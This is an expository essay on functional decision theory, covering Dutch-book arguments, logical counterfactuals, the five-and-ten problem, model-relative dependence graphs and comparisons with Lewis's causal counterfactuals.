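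The formula also requires the dependence graph, and logical induction hasn't produced one. In his 2019 comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski reported that it had so far yielded only "a kind of 'logically uncertain evidential conditional'", which resembles FDT in some problems but is closer in spirit to EDT. An agent using this conditional can estimate how likely the simulation is to print "one-box" given that her function outputs "one-box". She can also estimate how likely she is to have the lesion given that it outputs "smoke", and the method doesn't distinguish the two cases. Demski said the problem of specifying logical counterfactuals was serious enough to seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. He argued that even an EDT agent faces the problem if she can prove what she will do, because probabilities conditional on an act she is certain not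 to perform are undefined.

### A bet against an agent with two expectations

Perhaps the missing relation isn't worth looking for. Demski has argued that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose her money.

His first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses Death in Damascus and measures payoffs in utility. A CDT agent decides whether to stay or flee by something like a coin toss. While choosing, she treats Death's location as fixed and thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving.

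1. As part of her choice, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if she survives. By her causal reckoning it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts.
2. As soon as she has acted, and before she learns anything else, he offers her 0.5 in exchange for 3 units if she survives. She now reasons that Death predicted her, so she is sure to die, and she accepts.

If she dies, she has paid 1 and received 0.5. If she survives, the two payments of 3 cancel, and she has still lost 0.5. An FDT agent expects to die in either city, so she would refuse the first bet and avoid the loss.

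Demski later replaced this version with a more general one aimed at every theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, explicitly including timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. An FDT agent is vulnerable to this argument in the lesion case because her counterfactual and conditional expectations differ there. Suppose Fiona hasn't yet worked out whether she will smoke and puts the chance at 50%. With the figures above, she thinks she has a 50% chance of cancer overall and a 79.4% chance given that she smokes.

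1. Before she decides, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $2. If she smokes and gets cancer, he pays her $500. If she smokes and doesn't get cancer, she pays him $500. If she doesn't smoke, the ticket is void. Given that she smokes, she expects to gain $294 from it, and there is a 50% chance that she will smoke, so the ticket is worth $147 to her and she buys it.
2. As she decides, he offers to buy the ticket back for $1. She now considers setting her output to "smoke". This doesn't change her chance of cancer, which stays at 50%, so the ticket is worth nothing. If she sets her output to "don't smoke", the ticket is void. On either supposition, $1 is better than the ticket, so she sells.

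Fiona has lost $1 whether or not she smokes. The bookmaker knew only her two expectations about smoking and how likely she thought she was to smoke, all of which she knew too. Nothing happened between the two offers to justify a change of mind. An agent who used the conditional reading would value the ticket at $294 when she considered smoking, and would not sell it for $1 if she was going to smoke.

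The argument assumes that Fiona gives some probability to the act in question just before she decides, and that she prices the ticket by her ordinary probabilities beforehand and by her counterfactual ones while deciding. It also assumes that the offers do not alter how likely she is to smoke or to have the lesion, which Demski thinks reasonable if the sums are small. He acknowledges that this is an assumption that a counterfactual theory could in principle reject.

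The requirement of nonzero probability lets a committed smoker avoid losing money to the bookmaker. If Fiona is already certain that she will smoke, she puts her overall chance of cancer at 79.4%, which is also her chance given that she smokes. Her expectations about smoking therefore agree, and the bookmaker can't profit from them. Her expectations about abstaining still differ, but she is certain that she won't abstain, so she wouldn't pay anything for a ticket that depends on it. Demski accepts this and adds that the amount a bookmaker can extract shrinks as the act becomes less probable, and that realistic agents seldom know for certain what they will do.

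In discussion of the revised argument, a critic pointed out that the source of the uncertainty matters. Suppose Fiona always picks the act she thinks best, but a rare malfunction sometimes makes her do the other one. She will still buy a ticket on the act she doesn't intend. But when she malfunctions, she has no say in whether to sell the ticket back, and it may pay her. Her loss is then likely but not certain, so this isn't a Dutch book. Demski replied that a decision theory should give good advice to all agents, including those who don't reliably follow it, and that telling anyone to sell back the ticket is bad advice.

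Fiona might also choose her responses to both offers together. She would then see that buying and selling loses $1 and that doing neither loses nothing. This fits the spirit of FDT, whose followers prefer to settle in advance what they will do in each situation. But before she decides, she would have to refuse a ticket that is worth $147 by her own probabilities. She can avoid the loss only by ignoring the correlation when she bets, as she does when she acts.

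*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *The Philosophical Quarterly*) makes a related argument. It describes a scenario in which a CDT agent loses money in expectation through a single choice, and extends it to a Dutch book carried out over time. A defender of FDT may welcome this result because it targets CDT, but Demski's version should worry her more, because it requires only that the two expectations differ.

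### Accepting the collapse

A defender could accept that dependence is just conditional probability. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given a simple argument for this view. An agent choosing between two acts expects one set of outcomes if she does the first and another if she does the second, and she is really choosing between those sets. She never expects to get the outcomes that follow from a counterfactual "setting" of her act, so it is unclear why they should matter to her.

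Collapsing functional into evidential decision theory would answer much of MacAskill's case, since one calculator's display is good evidence of the other's whatever the minus sign means. Fiona would still take one box and cooperate with her twin, without needing a theory of implementation or a dependence graph.

She loses the lesion case, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as the problem in which FDT earns more than EDT. Without it, FDT's advantage over EDT is limited to problems in which the agent has already seen something, such as the contents of the box. The 2026 essay even claims that EDT agents do better in the lesion case, since they smoke less and so tend to be healthier. That holds only if the lesion still influences who smokes among people who follow EDT. If following EDT makes everyone abstain whether or not they have the lesion, EDT agents have it as often as anyone else and give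 up $1,000 without being any healthier.

A defender can accept the collapse into evidential decision theory and still argue that Fiona may smoke. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by making them crave it, and Fiona already knows how strong her craving is, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The conditional reading then allows her to smoke. But this argument doesn't work in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where she can't tell whether she has the lesion and the lesion changes the function she computes.

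The same reasoning also weakens the case for one-boxing. Demski notes that an EDT agent treats a predictor as correlated with her choice only if he has information about it that she lacks. If he is moderately good but knows no more than she does, her own knowledge accounts for the whole correlation and she takes both boxes. An EDT agent therefore two-boxes more readily than people commonly suppose. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions a more sweeping view, on which deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. That view would let an EDT agent smoke, but it would also have her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and forgo the million, because the prediction is in the past too.

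Conditioning also causes trouble when an agent considers an act she is unlikely to perform. One of Demski's correspondents described an agent choosing between two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, and a cosmic ray that scrambles her circuits lowers the value by 1,000. She means to go left, so almost the only way she could end up going right is if a ray hits her, and the conditional value of the right path is −1,010. She correctly goes left, but mostly because going right would be evidence that a ray had hit her. In a problem called Troll Bridge, similar reasoning leads to a bad choice. A troll destroys the bridge under any agent who crosses it because her logic is inconsistent. An agent who conditions on crossing can come to treat crossing as a sign of inconsistency, and so stay off a bridge that would have held.

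For this reason Demski doesn't conclude that agents should follow EDT. He proposes, as a constraint on theories of counterfactuals, that counterfactual and conditional expectations ought to agree whenever the act has nonzero probability. He calls this "almost the most boring possible answer" to the question of how counterfactuals work, because it leaves the interesting problems to the rest of the theory. The constraint also doesn't determine which expectation should change. If Fiona decided by coin toss over many similar decisions, smoking would stop being evidence of the lesion, and her conditional expectations would come to match her counterfactual ones. She could then smoke without the bookmaker being able to exploit her. But if she decides only once, by a process that the lesion may already have altered, the two expectations still differ, and she must either give up smoking or explain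 what her arrows mean.

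## The charge that verdicts become arbitrary or self-serving

If the arrows in Fiona's graph come from her own model, someone else might draw them differently. Suppose Nora and Omar have the same evidence about a predictor, including how his machine is wired. Nora's graph has an arrow from her output to his prediction, so she takes one box. Omar's graph has no such arrow, so he takes both. If the model-relative reply implies that neither has made a mistake, critics can charge that FDT's recommendation is arbitrary, because it depends on a difference that neither could justify to the other.

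Verdicts are said to become self-serving because an agent can adopt whichever model favours the act she already prefers. Someone tempted by the extra $1,000 can decide that the predictor only looks at eye colour. Someone who likes to think of herself as cooperative can decide that every opponent reasons just as she does. An agent can do this even when the evidence clearly favours one model, unlike Nora and Omar, who may both be sincere.

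### Who makes these charges

Critics of FDT have published parts of the arbitrariness charge. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls the choice between interpretations of a simulation arbitrary and concludes that FDT gives a single agent no definite advice. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* denies that there is any privileged way to judge how similar two algorithms are. Neither paper considers two agents whose models differ on what counts as an instance of the algorithm, so the case of Nora and Omar reconstructs what these critics could say against the model-relative reply.

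Jessica Taylor comes closer, and she once held a view like the one under attack. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she describes "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise, and says it leads to "a sort of relativism". Agents who have worked out different things accept different statements of the form "if I do this, that will follow", so one agent has trouble judging whether another's act was good. Her agents differ in what they know, so her complaint is milder than the charge about Nora and Omar. Demski, who suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, concedes that "greater indeterminacy is still worse", even for someone who already accepts some freedom in choosing probabilities.

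The charge that verdicts are self-serving is also a reconstruction. MacAskill and the 2026 essay accuse FDT's *defenders* of begging the question when they argue that FDT earns the most. Levinstein and Soares, for example, claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT agents outperform their rivals. MacAskill answers that the theories disagree about what expected utility is, so each does best by its own measure. A commenter on the 2026 essay wondered whether some people profess one-boxing strategically, planning to take both boxes when it matters. That would be insincerity about the theory, but an agent could follow the theory sincerely and still choose a convenient model.

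The charge is worth taking seriously. Demski says that an agent following updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, gets the highest expected value by its own prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. An agent that had tailored its prior to its wishes would meet that standard automatically. But Demski also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it and judge them by how they do in that set-up. This guards against tailored priors because the set-up doesn't change to suit the agent's model.

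### A stranger who cooperates one time in five

Nora plays a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger who cooperates 20% of the time whatever she does. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Nora likes cooperating, so she models the stranger as an instance of her decision function. She therefore expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and she cooperates. But the stranger cooperates 20% of the time whatever she believes, so she averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 points. Omar models the stranger as independent and defects, averaging 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 points.

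The opposite mistake also lowers the agent's payoff. Someone who wants to defect against her exact twin might persuade herself that he is like the stranger. She then expects 1.8 from defecting, but he defects as well, so she gets 1 when she could have had 3.

| | Against the stranger | Against an exact twin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent models the other player as her instance and cooperates | 0.6 | 3 |
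| Agent models the other player as independent and defects | 1.8 | 1 |

Nora also seems to gain nothing from the convenient model. If she enjoys cooperating, she can include the enjoyment in her payoffs. If the enjoyment is worth more than 1.2 points a game, she should cooperate with the stranger while modelling him accurately. If it is worth less, the convenient model leads her to give up more points than the enjoyment is worth to her.

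Bias matters most to an agent who is genuinely unsure. Let *q* be her credence that the other player's choice matches hers because it depends on hers, and suppose that otherwise he cooperates 20% of the time. Cooperating is then better when

$$3q+0.6(1-q) > q+1.8(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>0.375$$

An agent whose evidence supports a credence of 0.3 needs to shift that credence only slightly to cross this threshold. If she cooperates anyway, she loses an expected 0.24 points a game, judged by her own evidence.

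A biased search can supply that push without any wishful thinking. In pragmatic FDT, an agent looks for isomorphisms she can exploit and adopts the one with the highest expected payoff. Suppose she examines 20 players, none of whom is connected to her, and has an independent 5% chance of seriously overestimating each connection. The chance that she overestimates at least one is 64%, and a search for the most profitable connection will tend to pick out the mistakes. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* partly remedies this with its tests for whether the two systems diverge. She would do best to run those tests after choosing a candidate, on inputs she hadn't used to find it.

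Under that proposal, some models are better than others. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and a predictor goes by nationality alone. A Scot who takes one box because she thinks the predictor is simulating her is "simply mistaken", since she could take both boxes and still get the million. The agents whom the proposal allows to decide differently have discovered different things, whereas Nora and Omar have discovered the same things.

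### Models that survive every result

The stranger who cooperates 20% of the time is an easy case, because Nora can reject cooperation just by predicting him accurately. If he cooperates in 20% of the games in which she cooperates, cooperating earns her 0.6 on average. Defecting earns her at least 1, whatever she believes he would do in response.

Suppose that the stranger cooperates 60% of the time, again whatever she does. Nora earns 1.8 points a game by cooperating and would earn 3.4 by defecting. But she believes that he would always defect if she did, so she expects only 1 from defecting and keeps cooperating. She correctly predicts that he will cooperate in 60% of the games she actually plays. She earns 1.6 points a game less than she would by defecting, and she cannot learn this from her results. The same thing can happen with any stranger who cooperates more than a third of the time.

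In Newcomb's problem, too, the two sides can agree on every result and still disagree about what each would have earned by acting differently. Fiona always takes one box and finds the million, while Carl, the causal decision theorist, always takes both and finds $1,000. Each gets what they expected. But Carl says that Fiona's box was already full, so she could have had $1,000 more by taking both.

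Occasionally trying the other act reveals less than one might hope about how the predictor works. Suppose Nora sometimes takes both boxes because she feels like it, and box B is almost always empty when she does. A predictor who simulates her would produce this correlation, but so would one who reads a gene that causes the mood.

She could instead let a random device choose for her. Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this strategy in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that face an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. Under "epsilon-exploration", the agent takes each act with some small probability, in a way she can't predict. This gives her evidence about acts she would otherwise never take, but only about what happens when she takes them unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent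 judge of character. If the applicant steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, and stealing may look like a good option. If the applicant stole regularly, they wouldn't get the job.

Nora would draw the wrong conclusion from the experiment. A predictor who simulates her foresees that she normally takes one box, and fills box B. If her private coin then makes her take both, she gets $1,001,000. Repeated trials would suggest that his prediction has nothing to do with her choice. A randomised trial would avoid this error if an experimenter changed people's habits of choice before the predictor examined them. An agent acting alone can't run that trial once the predictor has already examined her.

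### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use it to show how a false estimate of an untried act can sustain itself even when the agent knows everything about its situation.

The agent is a computer program that knows its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs about what each act would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

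The argument depends on how formal logic treats "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, whatever B may be. Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a proof of *S* exists. The agent's search will find it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent then takes the $5.
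3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of *S* is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is an "if" statement with a false condition, which makes it true too.
4. Therefore, if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent knows its own code, so it can go through steps 1 to 3 and prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, covers exactly this situation. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. So *S* is provable.
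6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Writing □ for "it is provable that", the theorem used in step 5 is:

$$\Box(\Box S\rightarrow S)\rightarrow\Box S$$

Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. No step contains a logical error, and thinking longer doesn't help.

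Changes to the agent's design help only in some cases. An agent that looks for any proof about what the two acts yield, trying short proofs first, finds the sensible proof in the simple universe and takes the $10. But in a more complicated universe program with the same behaviour, the spurious proof can be the shortest. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the difficulty either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

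This agent isn't self-serving, since its model costs it $5. The model contains no statement that is false in the logical sense, and it correctly predicts what happens. The agent never tests its belief about the $10, because that belief keeps it from taking the $10. People may have equally absurd beliefs about acts they are sure they won't take. Someone certain to take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief does no harm because it steers her towards the better act, while the formal agent's belief steers it away from the better act.

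Demski and Garrabrant consider whether the trouble comes from looking for correct counterfactuals when there are none. They answer that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something in the real world to make decisions. The same answer applies to the model-relative reply. Even if Fiona can choose how to draw her arrows, some ways of drawing them lead an agent to take $5 over $10, and a defender of that reply has to explain what is wrong with those.

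### Starting from beliefs about consequences

Taylor proposed that the agent start from beliefs about the consequences of its acts that experience could refute. In the five-and-ten problem these are "if I take the $5, I will get 5" and "if I take the $10, I will get 10". The agent takes them from the description of its situation instead of deriving them from its own code. It has a belief about each act, including the one it won't perform, because both acts are possible and it could check either belief by acting. It then picks the act with the higher stated reward, taking the $10. Taylor calls this subjective implication decision theory.

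The proposal handles twins and does not require the agent to identify which systems run the same algorithm. The agent believes that it runs on a certain computer, and so that its acts and the computer's are always the same. If it also believes that a second computer started in the same state, changes by the same rules and receives the same observations, it can infer that the second computer will make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. It has no such belief about the stranger who cooperates 20% of the time, so it defects against him.

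Requiring an agent's beliefs to be ones that experience could refute somewhat limits self-serving verdicts. Nora couldn't protect her view of the 60% stranger by calling it a matter of interpretation, since "if I defect, he will defect" would probably prove false within a few tries. But she would have to defect to find out, and her belief gives her a reason not to.

By default, the proposal is also open to the five-and-ten error. Taylor points out that an agent may become sure of its action before it acts. It will then accept that any other action would lead to something terrible, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and so it does what it was sure it would do. One remedy is for the agent to "play chicken" by immediately taking any action it has proved it won't take. A consistent agent with this rule can never prove that it won't take an action, since it would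 respond to the proof by taking it. Demski objected that the agent would still go wrong in Troll Bridge, where it stays off a bridge that would have held, and Taylor agreed that this was a problem for such rules.

Partly to escape the relativism, Taylor moved to a view she calls policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot reads its own code, takes act X, and later confirms that code like its own always outputs X. According to Taylor, the robot should imagine that if it had taken Y, its code would have been different and it would have read different code. This imagined world is at least consistent, whereas it is impossible for the same code to produce Y.

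Demski objects that this view can lead to something very like self-serving verdicts. Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path that always gives a reward of 10 and a right path that gives 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world that gave it code for going right despite all its experience. Such worlds may be strange, and in some of them the right path may give 100. The agent might then keep going right to match the version of itself in such a world. Taylor replied that an agent that went right should conclude that it wasn't purely maximising its reward, since a true maximiser that went right would be stranger still. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to run into the problem.

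### Accuracy, coherence and simplicity

A defender might let agents draw the arrows in their own models but require those models to predict accurately, keep the agents' bets coherent and be as simple as the evidence allows. Each requirement rules out some convenient models.

Predictive accuracy rules out Nora's model of the 20% stranger but not her model of the 60% one. Demski and Garrabrant give a more general reason for caution. A Bayesian reasoner who spreads her confidence over many hypotheses will predict almost as well as the best of them, losing at most a fixed amount that depends on how much weight she first gave it. This guarantee holds even if the true description of the world isn't among her hypotheses, which is the normal situation for an agent smaller than her world. But in that case she isn't guaranteed to identify the causal structure correctly, so she can predict well even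 if her model has the wrong arrows, including ordinary causal ones.

The requirement of coherent bets relies on Demski's argument that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree about any act it might perform. It rules out Nora believing both that the stranger will probably cooperate *given* that she defects and that he would defect *if* she defected. But she can comply by dropping the first belief and keeping the second. The requirement also doesn't apply to acts that an agent gives zero probability, so it can't correct the agent who is certain that it will take the $5.

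Simplicity is more useful here. "He cooperates 60% of the time" is a simpler hypothesis than "he cooperates 60% of the time if I cooperate and never if I defect", and Nora has no evidence for the extra clause. Simplicity also counts against an agent who draws an arrow to one of two identical machines and not to the other. It helps less in choosing between a predictor who simulates her and one who reads a gene, since neither hypothesis is obviously simpler. And it helps little when Nora and Omar have the same complete description of the predictor's machine but disagree about whether to add an arrow to it, because counting the machine's parts doesn't settle that.

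### Whether winning selects a model

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue that performing well gives very little guidance about what to believe or how to decide. They address the common view that one should pick whichever decision theory wins, and distinguish four possible meanings of "winning".

It might mean avoiding sure losses. Betting arguments show that an agent is exposed to such losses unless her behaviour fits some set of probabilities and preferences, but they don't determine which set. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that an agent can avoid sure losses without precise probabilities. She can use a range of probabilities with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which determines which plans are permissible and leaves her to pick one. Nora and Omar could therefore both avoid sure losses.

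Winning might also mean doing as well as possible in the long run. The proofs that certain methods achieve this assume that the agent can observe how well she did and try again as often as she likes, so an agent who meets one predictor once can't rely on those proofs.

A third possibility is that a method wins if it has worked so far. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that past success matters only as evidence that the same mechanisms will operate next time. Suppose Nora has earned a million dollars from each of ten predictors who simulated her. This gives her a reason to take one box with the eleventh only if she thinks he works the same way. She can't base all her beliefs about mechanisms on the past success of her methods, because she would then need a reason to expect that success to continue.

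Finally, someone might favor a theory because it recommends what already seems right. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that someone who judges acts by their consequences can't test a theory by what it recommends. The charge of self-service applies here to theorists as well as agents. A defender who adjusts a model's arrows until it recommends both one-boxing and smoking has chosen the model for its verdicts, even if he has no personal interest in either act.

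Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that beliefs and decision rules have to rest partly on principles that people accept for their own sake, such as preferring simpler hypotheses. Defending this preference by its past success would be circular. They cite Yudkowsky's example of the hypothesis that preferring simplicity works until 8 October 2007 and then stops working. This hypothesis fits the evidence up to that date as well as the hypothesis that the preference keeps working, and it looks worse only to someone who already prefers simple hypotheses.

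Their argument is persuasive against using success to choose among models that fit the evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping Nora's model of the 20% stranger. She can reject that model by assuming only that he will keep playing as he has. No record could prove that past behavior will continue, but Nora and Omar both assume it whenever they make a forecast.

### One permissible belief or several

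The significance of the two charges depends on a wider disagreement about rational belief. On the strict view, a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in a statement. On the permissive view, it can support several, so two people with the same evidence may hold different degrees of belief without either being irrational.

If the strict view is right, Nora and Omar can't both be rational, and the charge of arbitrariness is false as stated. A self-serving agent is also at fault, since she believes something her evidence doesn't support. But a defender of FDT must then explain which belief the evidence supports, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for finding the arrows. The strict view can hold even if there is no hidden fact about the predictor's machine. If it is indeterminate whether his prediction depends on Nora's function, the one rational attitude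 may be to have little belief either way, as Field proposed, or to suspend judgement, as Clifton and DiGiovanni recommend when other principles don't settle a question. Nora and Omar would then both be too confident.

If the permissive view is right, the charge of arbitrariness is true, but how much it matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in dependence from 0.05 to 0.95. In Newcomb's problem with a million dollars in the box, one-boxing is best at every credence in that range, because the threshold is about 0.001. In the prisoner's dilemma with the point scores above, the threshold is 0.375, so two reasonable people can make opposite choices. An unrestricted constitutive reading would widen the permitted range to everything from 0 to 1, which would make the verdict arbitrary in every case.

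Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that "in some sense, probably, anything goes" in the choice of basic principles. They compare this with ethics, where people who doubt there are moral facts still reflect on which principles they find most compelling. Nora and Omar could reflect on their arrows in the same way, though they might still disagree.

Self-serving verdicts are harder to rule out on the permissive view. Suppose the evidence about an opponent permits credences from 0.3 to 0.5. If Nora uses 0.5 when she feels like cooperating and 0.3 when she feels like defecting, we can criticise her without settling which figure is right. For any fixed credence in that range other than 0.375, one of the two acts is better every time, so she does worse by alternating than by always choosing that act. A permissive defender can therefore require her to keep the same model in similar cases. But she meets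 that requirement if she settles on 0.5 because she likes cooperating and then keeps to it. In a game she plays only once, neither her bets nor her result would distinguish her from someone who reached 0.5 by weighing the evidence.

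## Comparison with the vagueness of causal counterfactuals

Nora and Omar share their evidence but draw different arrows, and FDT's critics count this against the theory. A defender can answer that causal decision theorists have the same problem. Under CDT, Carl should weigh what his act would cause, which depends on what would happen if he acted otherwise. Philosophers generally accept that such counterfactuals are vague. If that vagueness is acceptable in CDT, the defender argues, vagueness about instances is acceptable in FDT.

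Almost every useful term is vague in some cases, so the reply needs to show more than that both theories are vague. It matters whether the vagueness affects the cases that motivate each theory and, if it does, whether the admissible sharpenings recommend the same act in those cases.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

David Lewis developed one of the standard versions of CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), he observes that Newcomb's problem could not trouble an agent who knew exactly how everything she cares about depends on her present acts, because she would pick the act with the best result. Real agents are unsure about this dependence, so Lewis defines a *dependency hypothesis* as a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Levinstein and Soares borrowed the term for FDT.

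The agent works out the value of each act under each dependency hypothesis *K*, then averages the results using her present credences in the hypotheses:

$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,V(A\wedge K)$$

In Newcomb's problem, the agent divides her credence between the hypothesis that box B holds $1,000,000 whatever she does and the hypothesis that it is empty whatever she does. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more on either hypothesis. Her credences don't change when she considers an act, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff whatever those credences are.

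Lewis's formula doesn't specify what makes a dependency hypothesis true, much as FDT's formula doesn't specify what makes an arrow correct. An earlier version of CDT, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, uses counterfactual conditionals directly in the calculation. As Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by her probability that it *would* come about if she did the act. We can also state Lewis's hypotheses as sets of such conditionals, and the conditionals' vagueness then carries over to his theory.

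### Which possible world is closest

On Lewis's account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Measuring similarity by overall resemblance gives bad results. We think that if a president had pressed the button that launches his missiles, he would have started a war. But a world in which the wire failed and nothing happened would resemble ours far more than a world destroyed by war.

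Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answers with a ranking of the respects in which worlds can be similar. In order of importance, a close world should:

1. avoid large, widespread violations of our laws of nature;
2. match ours exactly in particular facts over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of our laws.

Approximate similarity in particular facts does little or nothing to make a world closer to ours, even where we care about those facts. Rough resemblance would therefore do little to make a war-free world closer, and erasing every trace of the pressed button would take a large violation of the laws of nature.

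Suppose Carl takes both boxes in a world whose laws fix every event. On Lewis's account, what box B would have contained if he had taken one box depends on which world where he does so is closest to ours. In one such world, history matches ours until just before he chooses, when a few extra neurons fire in violation of our laws. Box B's contents are the same as in ours. In another, the small violation happens days earlier and turns him into a habitual one-boxer, whom the predictor detects. This world also needs only one small violation, but it stops matching ours sooner, so the first is closer. A third world breaks none of our laws, but its entire past differs from ours, and Lewis ranks matching facts above avoiding a small violation. The first world is therefore the closest, so Carl's calculation favours two-boxing.

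Lewis accepts that counterfactuals are vague and that context partly settles how we should take them, and he doesn't claim that this ranking is the only one people use. In *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, he considers the claim that he would find a penny if he looked in his pocket. Its truth depends on the factual background. If his pocket contains a penny, we ignore worlds where it doesn't as "gratuitously unlike" ours.

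Lewis describes a harder case in his 1979 paper. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for a favour today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Each line of reasoning sounds right in its own context. The second is called *backtracking*, because it changes the past to fit a changed present. Lewis's ranking describes the usual reading, on which the past stays as it was, and CDT needs that reading.

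Other philosophers dispute the details. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives counterexamples to Lewis's weighting and proposes that a fact shared by two worlds adds to their closeness only if it has the same explanation in both. This changes some verdicts but not the one about Carl, because the predictor's earlier examination explains the contents of box B both in our world and in the closest one-boxing world. Armendt counts four versions of CDT and calls them "in spirit very much alike", though he thinks the differences matter philosophically. These differences haven't led causal decision theorists to disagree about Newcomb's problem.

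### A scanner that changes the verdict

Lewis's ranking does leave one question open that can affect a decision, namely how far back the past should change when we suppose a different act. If Carl's hand had moved differently, his brain would presumably have been in a different state just before. Lewis concedes that we should give up some of the immediate past to get an orderly transition from the actual past to the supposed present. He doesn't say exactly how long the transition should last, and ordinary talk about "what would have happened" doesn't settle it either.

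Suppose a scanner reads Carl's brain half a second before his hand moves, and a machine immediately puts $1,000,000 in box B if the pattern is one that precedes one-boxing. The scanner is 99% accurate. If the closest worlds differ from ours only after the scan, the contents of box B don't depend on his choice, and he should take both boxes. If they begin to differ a full second before the movement, the scan would have been different too, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Both orderings of worlds are consistent with the usual reading, but CDT gives opposite advice under them.

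Carl could avoid the problem by counting the decision in his brain, instead of the movement of his hand, as his act. The scan is then an ordinary effect of his act, so he takes one box. But this settles the case by choosing a description of the act, and the problem returns if the scan happens earlier, in the last stages of his deliberation.

Newcomb's original problem also has a reading on which causal reasoning favours one-boxing. Schwarz mentions Terry Horgan's observation that backtracking can seem natural when the predictor is highly reliable. We then hold fixed that the predictor is right, rather than holding the past fixed, and conclude that if Carl took one box, it would contain a million. Putting that conditional into Gibbard and Harper's formula makes one-boxing the better act. Schwarz replies that the other reading is still available, and is much more natural if the predictor is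 less reliable. So the vagueness of English counterfactuals affects the central case too, and CDT recommends two-boxing there by ruling out the backtracking reading.

### Choosing the variables

Pearl's causal graphs need no ranking of worlds, but someone has to choose their variables. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016), the philosopher James Woodward argues that some variables serve causal reasoning better than others. Among other things, it should be clear what changing a variable would involve, and it should be possible to set each variable without thereby setting the others.

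Total cholesterol is an example of a poorly chosen variable. Doctors distinguish two main kinds of cholesterol, one associated with a higher risk of heart disease and the other with a lower risk. The same total can come from different mixtures of the two, which may affect the heart differently. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to take a drug that lowers her total mostly by removing the protective kind. The drug looks good for her if her graph has a single node for the total, with an arrow to heart disease, but harmful if it has a node for each kind. Her verdict depends on her choice of variables, as Nora's and Omar's verdicts depended on their arrows.

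But she can resolve the question by finding a trial of the drug itself, which would show that her first graph lumped together things with different effects. It would show the same to any other patient, whatever graph they started with. No comparable trial can settle whether a predictor's machine computes Fiona's function once everyone knows how the machine works.

People can also mistake a question about variables for one about methods of changing them. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl defends treating obesity as a cause, although diet, exercise and surgery would each remove it in a different way, perhaps with different results. He argues that a counterfactual looks inconsistent only when someone confuses its supposition, such as that a person is not obese, with a particular external intervention that would make it true.

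### What an intervention is

Some philosophers hoped that causal graphs would explain what divides CDT from EDT. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that both theories could use ordinary conditional probabilities. The causal theorist would simply regard her act as an intervention, which breaks the link between the act and its usual causes. Schwarz raises three difficulties for this proposal in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*.

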